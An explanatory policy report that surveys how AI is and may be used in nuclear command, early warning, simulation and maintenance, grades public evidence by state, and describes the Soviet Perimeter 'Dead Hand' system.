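# AI in nuclear forces: built into the weapons, or used for early warning, data analysis and simulation?

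## The parts of a nuclear force and the computing already in them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for software that does tasks people would otherwise do by judgement, such as recognising an object in a satellite picture or answering a question. States with nuclear weapons already use a lot of software, some of it based on programs from the 1950s, and several are replacing their missiles, submarines and control networks while AI improves quickly. Whether AI will be "in" nuclear weapons depends partly on what counts as the weapon. The device that explodes is a small part of a large system, and software could be added to almost any part of that system. Most of the public detail is about American forces, because the United States publishes more than other nuclear-armed states do. Other states may well arrange things differently.

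### Warheads, carriers and the organisations behind them

The warhead is the part that explodes. A delivery vehicle takes it to the target, and can be a ballistic missile, which burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts along an arc through space, or a cruise missile, which flies through the air like a small pilotless aircraft. A plain gravity bomb just falls. The carrier holds the weapon until release, and can be a submarine, a bomber, or on land a silo or a heavy truck. The United States has bombers, submarines with ballistic missiles, and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, and officials call the three the triad.

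This hardware is of little use unless someone can learn of an attack, decide what to do and get an order through. The sensors, people, procedures and networks for doing so are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. They include warning radars and satellites, fixed command posts, a converted Boeing 747 that can serve as an airborne command post, and aircraft that relay orders to submerged submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) includes an estimate that the American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and that running and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) repeats a common description of NC3 as a "patchwork". Separate military services added pieces over decades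 without an overall design, so there is no single computer in which AI could be installed.

The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the U.S. Department of Defense's periodic statement of American nuclear policy, describes the laboratories and factories that support the country's nuclear forces. They make plutonium cores (called pits), uranium components, tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) and ordinary electronics, and they assemble and dismantle warheads. The country lost its capacity to make pits when the Rocky Flats plant closed in 1992, and the department wants to restore it at Los Alamos and Savannah River. Each year, the laboratory directors and military commanders judge whether the existing warheads would still work, which they have had to do without a nuclear explosive test since 1992.

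### What the control system has to do

In the same review, the U.S. Department of Defense gives NC3 five essential functions:

- detecting an attack, warning of it and characterising it, which means working out what is coming, from where and towards what;
- adaptive planning, so that staff can revise plans for using the weapons as events change;
- conferencing, which connects the President with advisers and commanders while they reach a decision;
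- receiving the President's orders and executing them;
- managing and directing the forces, a heading wide enough to take in training, deployment and upkeep.

Cortino and Murphy, who work from a slightly older but similar official list, expect the functions to become hard to separate in a crisis, when operators have to reconcile conflicting information quickly. The list is still useful, because a program that helps to detect missiles and one that transmits launch orders would both count as "AI in NC3" despite having very little else in common.

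All five functions serve two conflicting demands. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) defines positive control as ensuring that the forces can always use nuclear weapons exactly as ordered, and negative control as ensuring that they can never use them without explicit presidential authorisation. The pair is known in the field as the "always/never rule". For example, a lock that opens at the first try for a frightened crew under bombardment, with half its communications gone, helps positive control but may weaken negative control. A lock that requires several confirmations has the opposite problem. Any proposal to add AI has to meet both demands, and a system that made retaliation more certain could easily make an accident more likely.

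*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, gives numerical limits for the "never" half. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as an aircraft fire, the limit is one in a million per accident. Nobody could confirm such figures by trial and error, so designers rely on simple physical parts whose ways of failing they can analyse. They also prefer passive protection, which keeps working without power or people.

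Other safeguards rely on people and codes. The two-person rule requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Missile, submarine and bomber crews all need a code from outside the crew, sent in a message that the President has authorised. Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Not every weapon has all of these safeguards.

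A further safeguard inside the warhead bears directly on AI. Energy cannot reach the parts that set off the explosion until two independent switches have closed the circuit, and each switch responds only to its own pattern of electrical pulses. One pattern represents human intent. The weapon is designed so that it cannot store this pattern, and a person must enter it. The other represents the right kind of flight. Sensors such as accelerometers detect whether the weapon is moving as it would in a real delivery (for a ballistic missile, up through the atmosphere, out of it and back in), and the weapon stays safe if it departs from that path. In a crude physical sense, then, the last stage of arming already happens without a person in every modern American warhead. The human part comes earlier, and the design prevents a machine from supplying the intent.

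### Nearly seventy years of automation

The warning side of the system was automated early. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and had aircraft that could reach the United States over the Arctic. George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concluded that the country had practically no defence against them, and that it would need many radars close together and a central computer to process their signals as they arrived. When Valley telephoned computer manufacturers, they dismissed him as a crackpot, according to a history published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the research centre that MIT founded to develop this defence.

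The result was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Radars detected approaching aircraft and sent reports over telephone lines to a direction centre. A computer there combined the reports into tracks, and the centre alerted air bases and missile batteries, assigned fighters to the bombers and sent the pilots updated target positions until they reached them. The first of these computers went into operation in July 1958. Each one weighed 250 tons and contained 49,000 vacuum tubes, and the programs ran to more than half a million lines of code, by far the largest anyone had written. The system was only partly automatic, and every direction centre had over a hundred stations for human operators. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat by the time the Air Force finished the network in 1963. Some sites stayed in operation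 until 1982.

Computers could predict a ballistic missile's path more easily than a bomber's, because a missile can't turn like a piloted aircraft and follows an arc that can be calculated from a few measurements once its engines stop. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, describes how the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System used this predictability. Giant fixed radars at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska swept two fans of radio energy across the sky, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A computer used an object's position, course and speed to estimate its path and predict the point of impact to within about 300 miles. The results went to a command centre in Colorado, where the information on display included the minutes remaining until the next impact. The Air Force declared the Thule site operable by hand on 31 December 1960 and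 operable automatically a month later.

The planners wanted at least fifteen minutes of warning. In that time bombers could take off and scatter, and missiles could be launched. A commander can recall the bombers but not the missiles. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands, and it makes lives depend on the quality of the warning software. A state that waits for the first explosions loses some of its forces, perhaps many, but learns whether the warning was true.

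In 1970 the United States began to deploy the Defense Support Program, satellites 22,300 miles up that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust against the Earth. Early models had 2,000 infrared detectors and later ones had 6,000, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Defense Support Program Satellites*. Upgrades also increased the processing on board, so that the satellite itself could reject more "clutter" (signals that do not come from missiles). By then, computers processed the raw measurements before officers saw them at nearly every step of warning, and people decided whether to believe the results.

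### Written rules and fitted models

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) begins by observing that automation and AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades. This is true but can mislead, because the current argument is about a different kind of software. The older AI was mostly rule-based, meaning that programmers wrote down what the software should do in each case. According to the paper, missile warning still relies on such rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then check the result.

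The programmer of a rule-based missile detector decides in advance what a missile looks like to the sensor, perhaps a source of a certain brightness that lasts a certain time and moves in a certain way. When the rule fails, engineers can find the reason and add another rule. In October 1960, the rising moon set off the new radar at Thule, and engineers fixed the error by keeping echoes from the moon out of the computer.

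In machine learning, engineers collect recordings labeled with the right answer (missile, aircraft, sunlight on cloud), and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model, called parameters, until the model's answers match the labels. In deep learning, the form behind most recent progress, the parameters are arranged in many successive layers, and the largest models have billions of parameters or more. Nobody writes the rule for identifying a missile. Whatever rule the model uses is spread across its parameters, where a person cannot read it. A trained model can pick up patterns too subtle or too numerous for anyone to write down. But when it makes a mistake, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers retrain it on more examples, test it again, and hope that the repair has not broken something else.

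Mishra and Reiner emphasize determinism, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can inspect and verify. Inspection seems more important than determinism. A fitted model with frozen parameters can be perfectly repeatable, but nobody can tell from its parameters how it will respond to an input unlike anything in its training. That is a serious gap for a job where the designers' standard is one failure in a billion.

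A large language model is a machine learning system trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next fragment of a passage. Further training enables it to answer questions, write code and operate other software. Developers call it an agent when it pursues a goal through a series of such actions. Unlike warning software, which does one thing, a language model will attempt nearly any task that can be put into words, including summarising intelligence or drafting a plan. It can also state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, and in normal use it may give different answers to the same question. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists unreliable output among the factors that could slow the adoption of AI in nuclear forces.

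### Three ways of building AI into a weapon

People who ask whether AI will be "integrated into nuclear weapons" may mean any of three things, and much of the confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

AI could be built into the weapons in three places. The first is the decision to launch, which an AI system would make itself or carry out without a person's further consent. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet system for getting launch orders through if an attack had destroyed the leadership. The second is arming, where software would determine whether a warhead can detonate, a job now done by codes and switches. The third is steering the weapon or its carrier after release. Every long-range missile already guides itself for at least part of its flight, so in that respect steering is the most ordinary of the three, though it sounds the most like a "robot nuclear weapon".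 A cruise missile that used a trained model to recognise the ground beneath it would still fly only when somebody launched it.

All three are direct integration. Everything else is a supporting use, in which AI informs, simulates, inspects or maintains, and a person or another system acts on its output. Supporting uses include attack warning, intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, simulation of detonations, and the manufacture and repair of warheads.

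The line between AI built into weapons and AI in supporting uses is clear enough for classifying cases, but it doesn't show how dangerous each case is. A President might have ten minutes to respond to a screen that reports two hundred incoming missiles, with no independent way to check it. The software on that screen is a supporting use, but it may already have determined the President's decision. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person takes a positive step. (With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself and the person can only watch and stop it.) The President in this example is in the loop, which guarantees that a person acts but not that they have enough information or time to think. American policy partly addresses this, since the Congressional Research Service quotes the 2022 commitment as covering "all actions critical to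 informing and executing decisions by the President", which includes providing the information behind an order. It is less clear how many of the earlier steps in producing that information are covered, and SIPRI has called for more work to clarify the key concepts of human control.

These terms make the question specific enough to answer. Will any nuclear-armed state let a fitted model decide whether to launch, control arming, or steer a nuclear weapon or its carrier? Or will such models stay in the supporting work, and if so, in which parts of it? The answer may differ between functions. A government could sincerely forbid AI in the launch decision and still put a neural network in the missile's guidance the same year.

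## What nuclear-armed states have announced, and how to grade it

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, wrote in September 2026 that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems (*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*). Two months later, in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) described existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and treated AI as a way they could be improved. The two may not disagree, since "nuclear systems" can mean a warning satellite or a laboratory's design software.

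Four questions sort out most claims of this kind:

1. Which function is the AI supposed to perform? "AI in NC3" is too broad to grade, while "software that proposes targets to planners" is narrow enough.
2. Who says so, and how would they know? A commander describing their own command is usually a better source than a trade magazine, although commanders also have budgets to defend.
3. How firmly does the evidence show it? The answer is the evidence grade.
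4. Does the source say AI, or only automation?

The last question rules out more claims than one might expect, because missiles can guide themselves without machine learning. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, has a sophisticated navigation system but isn't programmed to learn or adapt. The Trident missile on American submarines uses star sightings to correct its course in flight, but she found no explicit mention of AI in connection with it.

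### Five grades of evidence

The grades are:

- In service: people in the force or its laboratories use the software now, and the state or the operator has confirmed it.
- Funded programme: a contract, a budget line or a named project pays for the work.
- Research demonstration: someone has built the thing and reported a test, on the real equipment or on a stand-in.
- Proposal: an official or expert from the state itself says that AI should or will do the job, without pointing to a project.
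- Outside attribution: foreign officials, analysts or journalists say that the state is doing it, and the state has not confirmed it.

A grade of outside attribution means only that the claim is unconfirmed. The source may be a foreign intelligence service that knows about a system crews use every day, or a journalist guessing from a brochure, and the public usually can't tell which. The grade therefore shouldn't be read as the weakest.

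The grades also depend on how much a state publishes. An American project can be graded "funded programme" because public budget hearings and press releases describe it, while an identical project elsewhere may have no public record. An empty entry for Pakistan is therefore weak evidence that Pakistan has done nothing.

### Grading a commander's testimony

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, submitted a written statement to a Senate subcommittee. In the passage on AI, which Saalman reproduces, Cotton wrote that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said this required data scientists, and advanced computing platforms at several levels of secrecy. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture",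 and he repeated the existing commitment to keep a human in the loop.

The function is decision support, meaning software that summarises, forecasts or proposes options for the people making decisions. That description is loose enough to cover both software that helps a staff officer compare bomber schedules and software that ranks retaliatory options for the President. "Nuclear systems architecture" is even looser, since it could include almost everything in NC3.

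Few people could have known more about the command's plans than Cotton. But a command also uses its posture statement to ask Congress for money and people, and Cotton asks for data scientists in the same passage. An officer in that position has good reason to sound modern, but much less reason to invent a programme that senators could ask to inspect.

Cotton's passage should be graded as a proposal. "In service" would need a statement that the command uses a particular tool, and Cotton writes in the future tense. "Funded programme" would need a contract or a project, and he names neither. He describes no test, so the passage isn't evidence of a research demonstration. Outside attribution doesn't apply, because he was speaking for his own command. His phrase about bridging a gap even suggests that the nuclear architecture had little machine learning in it in March 2025.

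Cotton's statement is unusually clear on the fourth question, because he names machine learning and not just faster computers. It therefore grades as a proposal, from an excellent source, for an unspecified kind of decision support. It shows that the officer responsible for the forces told Congress he wanted such support, but it falls well short of showing that the Pentagon is putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons. The grade applies to March 2025. The command was short of data scientists then, but it could easily have working tools by the end of 2026.

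### The SIPRI survey and its sources

Saalman's survey, which SIPRI published in February 2026, collects much of the public evidence on China, India and the United States. The first half covers each government's stated nuclear policy, NC3 structure and positions on military AI in international forums. For the second half, on equipment, Saalman searched technical papers, news reports and company publicity for nuclear and "nuclear-related" systems with the strongest potential for AI, and sorted them by function, such as precision guidance, situational awareness, simulation and maintenance.

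Saalman found that the United States publishes by far the most about AI in its nuclear forces. China is a distant second, and India publishes almost nothing. Reports on equipment are more evenly spread across the three countries. Saalman therefore suggests that diplomats could make more progress by discussing particular functions than by comparing general declarations about human control. This is a sensible use of the survey, even if some of its entries are wrong.

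The survey needs more careful reading as evidence of what states have built. Saalman acknowledges that information about AI's exact role in a system is not always available, and many entries use "may", "could" or "potential". The executive summary drops much of this caution. In a list of AI functions, it states that China "has integrated" decision-making and situational awareness in two bombers, the H-6N and the H-20. The body of the survey says that the same bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion", and the source it cites there is an online magazine article about the H-20. Someone who read only the summary would grade the claim as in service, but the body supports only a weak outside attribution.

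Checking dates can also reveal a weak entry. According to the survey, India's nuclear-capable Rafale fighters, which arrived between 2016 and 2022, include an AI image processor made by the French company Thales. One of the survey's sources is a November 2024 article about Thales upgrading the Rafale's reconnaissance pod with AI. If that upgrade is the processor Saalman means, India's aircraft would have needed a refit after delivery, and Saalman doesn't mention one.

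The word "nuclear-related" adds to the difficulty because it also covers conventional drones, anti-drone systems and underwater vehicles, on the grounds that they could threaten or protect nuclear forces. These systems may matter a great deal in a war, but a country that hunts submarines with an AI-equipped drone has not thereby put AI in its own nuclear arsenal.

The survey is strongest where it draws on purchasing records. For China, Saalman relies repeatedly on a 2021 study in which Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, examined contracts that the Chinese military had awarded. A contract identifies the buyer, supplier and product, and proves that the buyer was willing to pay, though not that the product worked.

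### The United States: firm evidence in the laboratories

The American triad's new weapons are the Sentinel missile, the Columbia-class submarine and the B-21 bomber. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 estimate by the Congressional Budget Office that operating and modernising the whole nuclear force will cost $946 billion over ten years. The $154 billion for NC3 is about a sixth of that.

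This budget is large enough to include AI, but a new missile can have new electronics without any machine learning. Saalman cites no official statement that the Sentinel, the Columbia class or the B-21 includes AI. The evidence for the control network is Cotton's proposal and a list of systems at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center that, according to Saalman, could use AI. The list includes very-low-frequency radio receivers, communications terminals for bomber crews and the conference calls that connect the President with advisers. These are possible uses, so the grade is again "proposal".

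One funded programme comes close to being AI for nuclear command. In December 2024 the US Defense Department announced four pilot projects using the most advanced AI models to support fifteen kinds of work, including command and control, decision support, software development and cyber security. The announcement covered military and office work in general, so it isn't evidence of AI in nuclear command, though nuclear planners may well end up with the same tools, particularly if they already share networks and contractors with the rest of the department.

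The evidence is much firmer for the laboratories. The Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for the warheads, says that AI already augments the modelling and simulation it uses to maintain the stockpile. That statement is enough to grade simulation as in service. The NNSA has also published a strategy for AI in nuclear deterrence, which covers the design, manufacturing, certification and surveillance of warheads. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, and that it would work with Microsoft to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Most of the work at those laboratories is unrelated to warheads, so we can infer little about weapons from that number.

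Maintenance ranks a little lower. An Air Force article from July 2024 describes small drones, supplied by named companies, that make inspecting the B-52 bomber quicker and safer by collecting data on its outer surface. It is less clear how much of this is AI. The office in charge of the F-35 fighter, one version of which can carry nuclear bombs, has chosen the company C3 AI to help predict when aircraft will be ready to fly. Both count as funded programmes for aircraft that have nuclear missions among many others, but neither proves that AI is used to maintain the nuclear weapons themselves.

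President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and the AI Action Plan of that July prioritizes competitiveness. The Trump administration did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025, so the 2022 commitment to a human in the loop has no formal successor. However, nobody had explicitly overturned the commitment when Saalman wrote, and Cotton repeated it two months into Trump's term.

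### China: two passages in one white paper

In November 2025 China's government published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, its first white paper on arms control in twenty years. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that the white paper may disappoint readers who hoped for detail about China's arsenal, and said such openness was never likely.

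One passage of China's policy paper describes a "lean and effective" nuclear force with improved early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* points out that this touches on, but does not confirm, an American intelligence claim that China is preparing to be able to launch on warning. In another passage, on military AI, the government calls for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for "relevant weapons systems" to stay under human control. Saalman notes that this wording is broader than the specifically nuclear commitment Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had made a year earlier.

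Only the second passage mentions AI, and it doesn't mention the nuclear functions named in the first. The Chinese government doesn't announce in either passage that it is building AI into its nuclear command, and combining the two would wrongly suggest that it does.

In a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which Saalman summarises, outside analysts Wood, Stone and Corbett describe a layered network of new radars and warning satellites that send data to joint command posts. In a nuclear campaign, they expect orders to go straight from the Central Military Commission in Beijing to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands to save time. More sensors and less time would give Chinese officers a strong reason to want software that sorts the data. Saalman writes that AI would "ostensibly" help, and that caution is right because having a reason to adopt AI doesn't show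 that China has adopted it.

There is better evidence of research. In 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers from the Air Force Early Warning Academy had developed AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders, which are harder to track than ordinary ballistic warheads because they manoeuvre on the way to their target. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's nuclear weapons laboratory, has links to published work on neural networks that reconstruct clouds of moving particles from holograms and on deep learning that simulates the debris from very fast collisions. Either technique could help weapons designers, but both also have civilian uses. None of the papers in the survey describes a warhead, so they can support a grade no higher than research demonstration.

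Chinese military buyers went further with satellites and intelligence. Contracts from 2020 cover image analysis, systems that combine data from several sources, and a system that processes text in many languages. The contracts fund general military programmes, and the nuclear forces could be among the customers.

Chinese scholars have argued both for and against AI in nuclear forces. Chen and Zhu, in a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, suggested that better reconnaissance could calm a crisis by giving leaders more credible information about an opponent. They also feared that the United States would use AI to find and track the mobile missile launchers China relies on to survive a first strike. In 2022 a scholar at Dalian Maritime University listed more reliable early warning, better nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and even autonomous nuclear delivery platforms among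 the ways AI might reduce nuclear risk. These are academics' views and don't commit the Chinese government to anything.

The fear about mobile launchers resembles an American one about submarines. Christenson, in a 2024 paper for a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, worried that AI and better sensors would expose American submarines, and suggested mobile land-based missiles as one possible remedy. Some writers on each side therefore doubt that their own country's weapons will stay hidden, and AI could lead both sides to change their arsenals even if neither builds it into its weapons.

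Chinese articles on military AI often review American systems and cite Western studies. Western analysts then read these articles for clues about Chinese plans, so some of what they find is probably Western work in translation. An article in a Chinese journal about AI in nuclear command may be evidence of Chinese interest, but the reader has to check which country's command system it describes.

### Russia: an air conditioner and a lot of articles

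Russian officials have published little about AI in their nuclear forces, but Russian officers and military engineers write about it in professional journals. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) surveys that literature. Its material on early warning, command and supporting tasks comes mainly from military journals, and its material on strategic stability comes from international relations journals. Few authors write for both kinds of journal. The officers discuss equipment and procedures, while the scholars discuss diplomacy and deterrence, so neither group gives a full account of what Russia might do.

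Vasily Burenok, the head of a Defence Ministry research institute and one of the most prominent Russian authors on military AI, calls it one of the main directions of technical progress. Other authors quoted in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* want automated systems to improve commanders' decisions, and complain that the data are too plentiful, too varied and often contradictory. This familiar argument for machine learning counts as a proposal. The extracts also describe a missile launch that Russia's warning system detected. Radars and command posts established that a launch had occurred, but personnel decided whether it was valid after analysing the missile's flight. Much like its American counterpart, the system automates detection and leaves the final judgement to people.

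The most concrete Russian case concerns maintenance. Dmitry Stefanovich, writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, describes a neural network that its developers reported in 2018. It was meant to estimate the remaining working life of components in the Strategic Missile Forces' missile systems. The method depends on choosing which measurements reveal wear and how much weight to give each. The developers confirmed that it worked in a full-scale experiment on air conditioning.

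This is a real research demonstration, but it used air conditioners as a stand-in for missiles. Engineers can observe wear in air conditioners cheaply and often, while missiles spend years waiting and almost never fly, so there are far fewer missile failures for a model to learn from. A successful test on air conditioners is therefore only weak evidence that the method would work on missiles. The case also shows why the European Leadership Network urges states to study how supporting systems affect critical ones. If a model that predicts how long parts last is wrong about a whole batch, commanders could be mistaken about how many missiles work, even though the model doesn't launch anything.

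Later evidence is mostly about the armed forces in general. The Defence Ministry adopted a concept for the use of AI in 2022. TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025) reports that the defence minister, Andrey Belousov, told an annual meeting in December 2025 that AI would help commanders and officers "at all levels" make decisions more efficiently. Taken literally, this includes the missile forces, but Belousov did not name them in that remark. TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* (2025) reports that on the same day the commander of those forces, Sergey Karakayev, said that their fleet of drones had more than doubled in a year and that drones for reconnaissance and strikes would follow. His remark has no grade because he did not mention AI in it, and a person can fly a drone by remote control.

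The American think tank CNAS (2024) judged that Russia is likely to apply AI in the "command, control, management, and use" of its nuclear forces. This is an outside prediction of what Russia intends to do, and it covers so many functions that almost any development would confirm it. Western analysts have also said that Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone, uses AI.

It is unclear whether Russia could do all this soon. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from CSIS, another American think tank, describes common technical standards, a move to a Russian-controlled operating system and, from 2025, systematic collection of data on drone operations and strikes. The immediate purpose is tactical software for the battlefield, and institutional problems still limit how well the command systems work together. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian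 nuclear weapons, 2025* describes a nuclear modernisation programme in its late stages that faces further delays. The specialist blog *Russian strategic nuclear forces* reported in December 2025 that Russia had finished deploying Yars missiles at Kozelsk and, eleven days later, that its early-warning satellites were "not in good shape". Software can't make up for missing satellites, though it can get more out of weak sensor data.

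### India: missile factories and official silence

India's published account of its nuclear command dates from 2003. Only a Political Council under the Prime Minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. An Executive Council under the National Security Advisor advises it and carries out its orders. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but reserves the right to use them in response to a major biological or chemical attack.

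India's government has said almost nothing about AI in its nuclear forces, though it says a lot about military AI in general. In 2018 a Defence Ministry task force listed nuclear warfare among the areas for AI but gave no specifics. In July 2022 the ministry's production department published a long catalogue of military AI, from autonomous vehicles to logistics. Most of the projects concern borders, terrorism and conventional war, and according to Saalman the word "nuclear" does not appear. Saalman also reports that Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject with her. Retired officers and academics have raised the nuclear questions instead, and have mostly recommended human oversight and transparency.

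One exception is a February 2025 statement by the director of the Defence Research and Development Laboratory that it was using AI to streamline missile production, including the Agni and Prithvi families, both of which have nuclear roles. The director is the official in charge and described a specific function in the present tense, so the claim would count as in service. But Saalman's source is a single report on an Indian defence website. She also counts the Akash among missiles that carry nuclear warheads, although it is an anti-aircraft missile. The grade should carry a warning about the sourcing. If the report is accurate, AI is being used in the factory, where a mistake would be expensive but engineers would have time to catch it.

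Other Indian entries describe possible uses. Saalman notes that semiconductors made in India could go into computers that model nuclear explosions, and that fusion research could help simulate weapons. The same is true of any country with a chip factory or a fusion programme, so these entries receive no grade.

### Britain, France and the states that publish least

Britain and France both stress human intervention in nuclear decisions, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), which compares the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The European Leadership Network (2025), which commissioned the comparison, later stated that all five are considering AI in their nuclear operations, including functions that could affect nuclear decisions directly or indirectly, because of ageing equipment and the fear of falling behind.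 In the next paragraph, however, it writes that several uses in and around NC3 are "probably being considered". For Britain and France, this is an outside organisation's view that they are interested in AI, and it is not evidence that either has a working system.

Two companion studies cover the British and French debates. Saltini (2023), in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, examines British literature on AI in defence and NC3, and how the Ministry of Defence and independent scholars would reduce the risks. The European Leadership Network's *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* relies on official strategies and speeches, scholarly work, and articles officers wrote during advanced military education. The officers' articles can show what future commanders take seriously, but they aren't evidence of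 which systems French command posts use. A US government arms control bureau paid for the project, which may help explain why the studies concentrate more on risks and common rules than on inventories of equipment, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

France has a plausible supporting use for AI in its airborne nuclear forces. Thales has advertised AI for the Rafale's reconnaissance pod, and French Rafales can carry nuclear missiles. But an image processor on a multi-purpose fighter is primarily a conventional tool, and its nuclear role is an inference.

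There is very little to grade for Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Saalman's survey covers only China, India and the United States, and Saltini's covers only the five treaty powers. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so an official statement about AI in them is very unlikely. Pakistan and North Korea may have the strongest reasons to want quicker warning or more dependable retaliation, since their forces are small and an enemy could hope to destroy them early. They may also lack the data and sensors to build AI systems for these purposes. Either guess would be outside attribution with no supporting evidence.

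### States and functions compared

The table gives the firmest grade that public evidence supports for each function. "None found" means no claim was specific enough to grade. "General military" marks programmes that the nuclear forces might share but nobody has described as nuclear.

The two columns for direct integration contain outside attribution at best, while the evidence is strongest for laboratories and factories. This difference is probably partly real, because a laboratory can check a simulation against experiments and discard it if it is wrong. But secrecy exaggerates the difference, since laboratories advertise their AI to recruit scientists and win budgets, while command posts have no comparable reason to publicize their work.

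| State | Launch decision or arming | Steering the weapon or its carrier | Attack warning | Intelligence and advice to commanders | Simulation and design | Manufacture and maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None found | None found | Proposal | Proposal; funded programme (general military) | In service | Funded programme |
| China | None found | Outside attribution | Research demonstration | Funded programme (general military) | Research demonstration, with no stated weapons use | None found |
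| Russia | None found | Outside attribution | Proposal | Proposal | None found | Research demonstration, on a stand-in |
| India | None found | Outside attribution | None found | Outside attribution | None found | In service, on one media report |
| Britain | None found | None found | None found | Outside attribution | None found | None found |
| France | None found | None found | None found | Outside attribution | None found | None found |
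| Pakistan, North Korea, Israel | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

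## Whether a machine could be given the decision to launch

No nuclear-armed state has announced that it lets AI decide whether to launch, and no public evidence shows one doing so in secret. The Soviet Union built something fairly close with Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which went into service in the 1980s. It was meant to get launch orders to the missiles after an attack had killed the people who would normally give them. It needed no machine learning, because its designers chose a few conditions in advance and connected them to radios and rockets.

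### How Perimeter works

One of the first public descriptions came from a former American missile officer. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated the key details. In this account, Perimeter works as follows:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, sends a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that normally stop lower commands from launching anything.
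2. Equipment at the station checks for two things, a break in communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions in the vicinity.
3. If it detects both, it puts together a launch order, complete with codes, and transmits it through a buried low-frequency antenna to communications rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. These rockets record the order and launch themselves. For about thirty minutes they fly over the missile fields and broadcast it.
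5. Nuclear missiles within range receive the order and fire, without any action by their local crews.

The Soviet Union rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated the radio station, which sent the order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked two launches forty minutes apart that looked like an ordinary test.

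Accounts differ on how much people had to do. Blair wrote that a small team at the station had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was automatic. Thompson (2009) interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* and described a larger human role. In this account, once an official had switched the system on, it would use seismic, radiation and pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it would test its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and somewhere between fifteen minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, since leaders who could order a launch were presumably alive. If the links had failed, the authority to launch would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

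Soviet planners also considered a version with nobody in the bunker but rejected it, according to the historian David Hoffman, whom ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* cites. Hoffman says the rejected version was called "Dead Hand", which may explain some of the confusion. The later accounts are probably more accurate than Blair's, but all of them depend on a small group of former insiders. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* describes widespread disagreement about how autonomous the system was, and some about whether it still exists.

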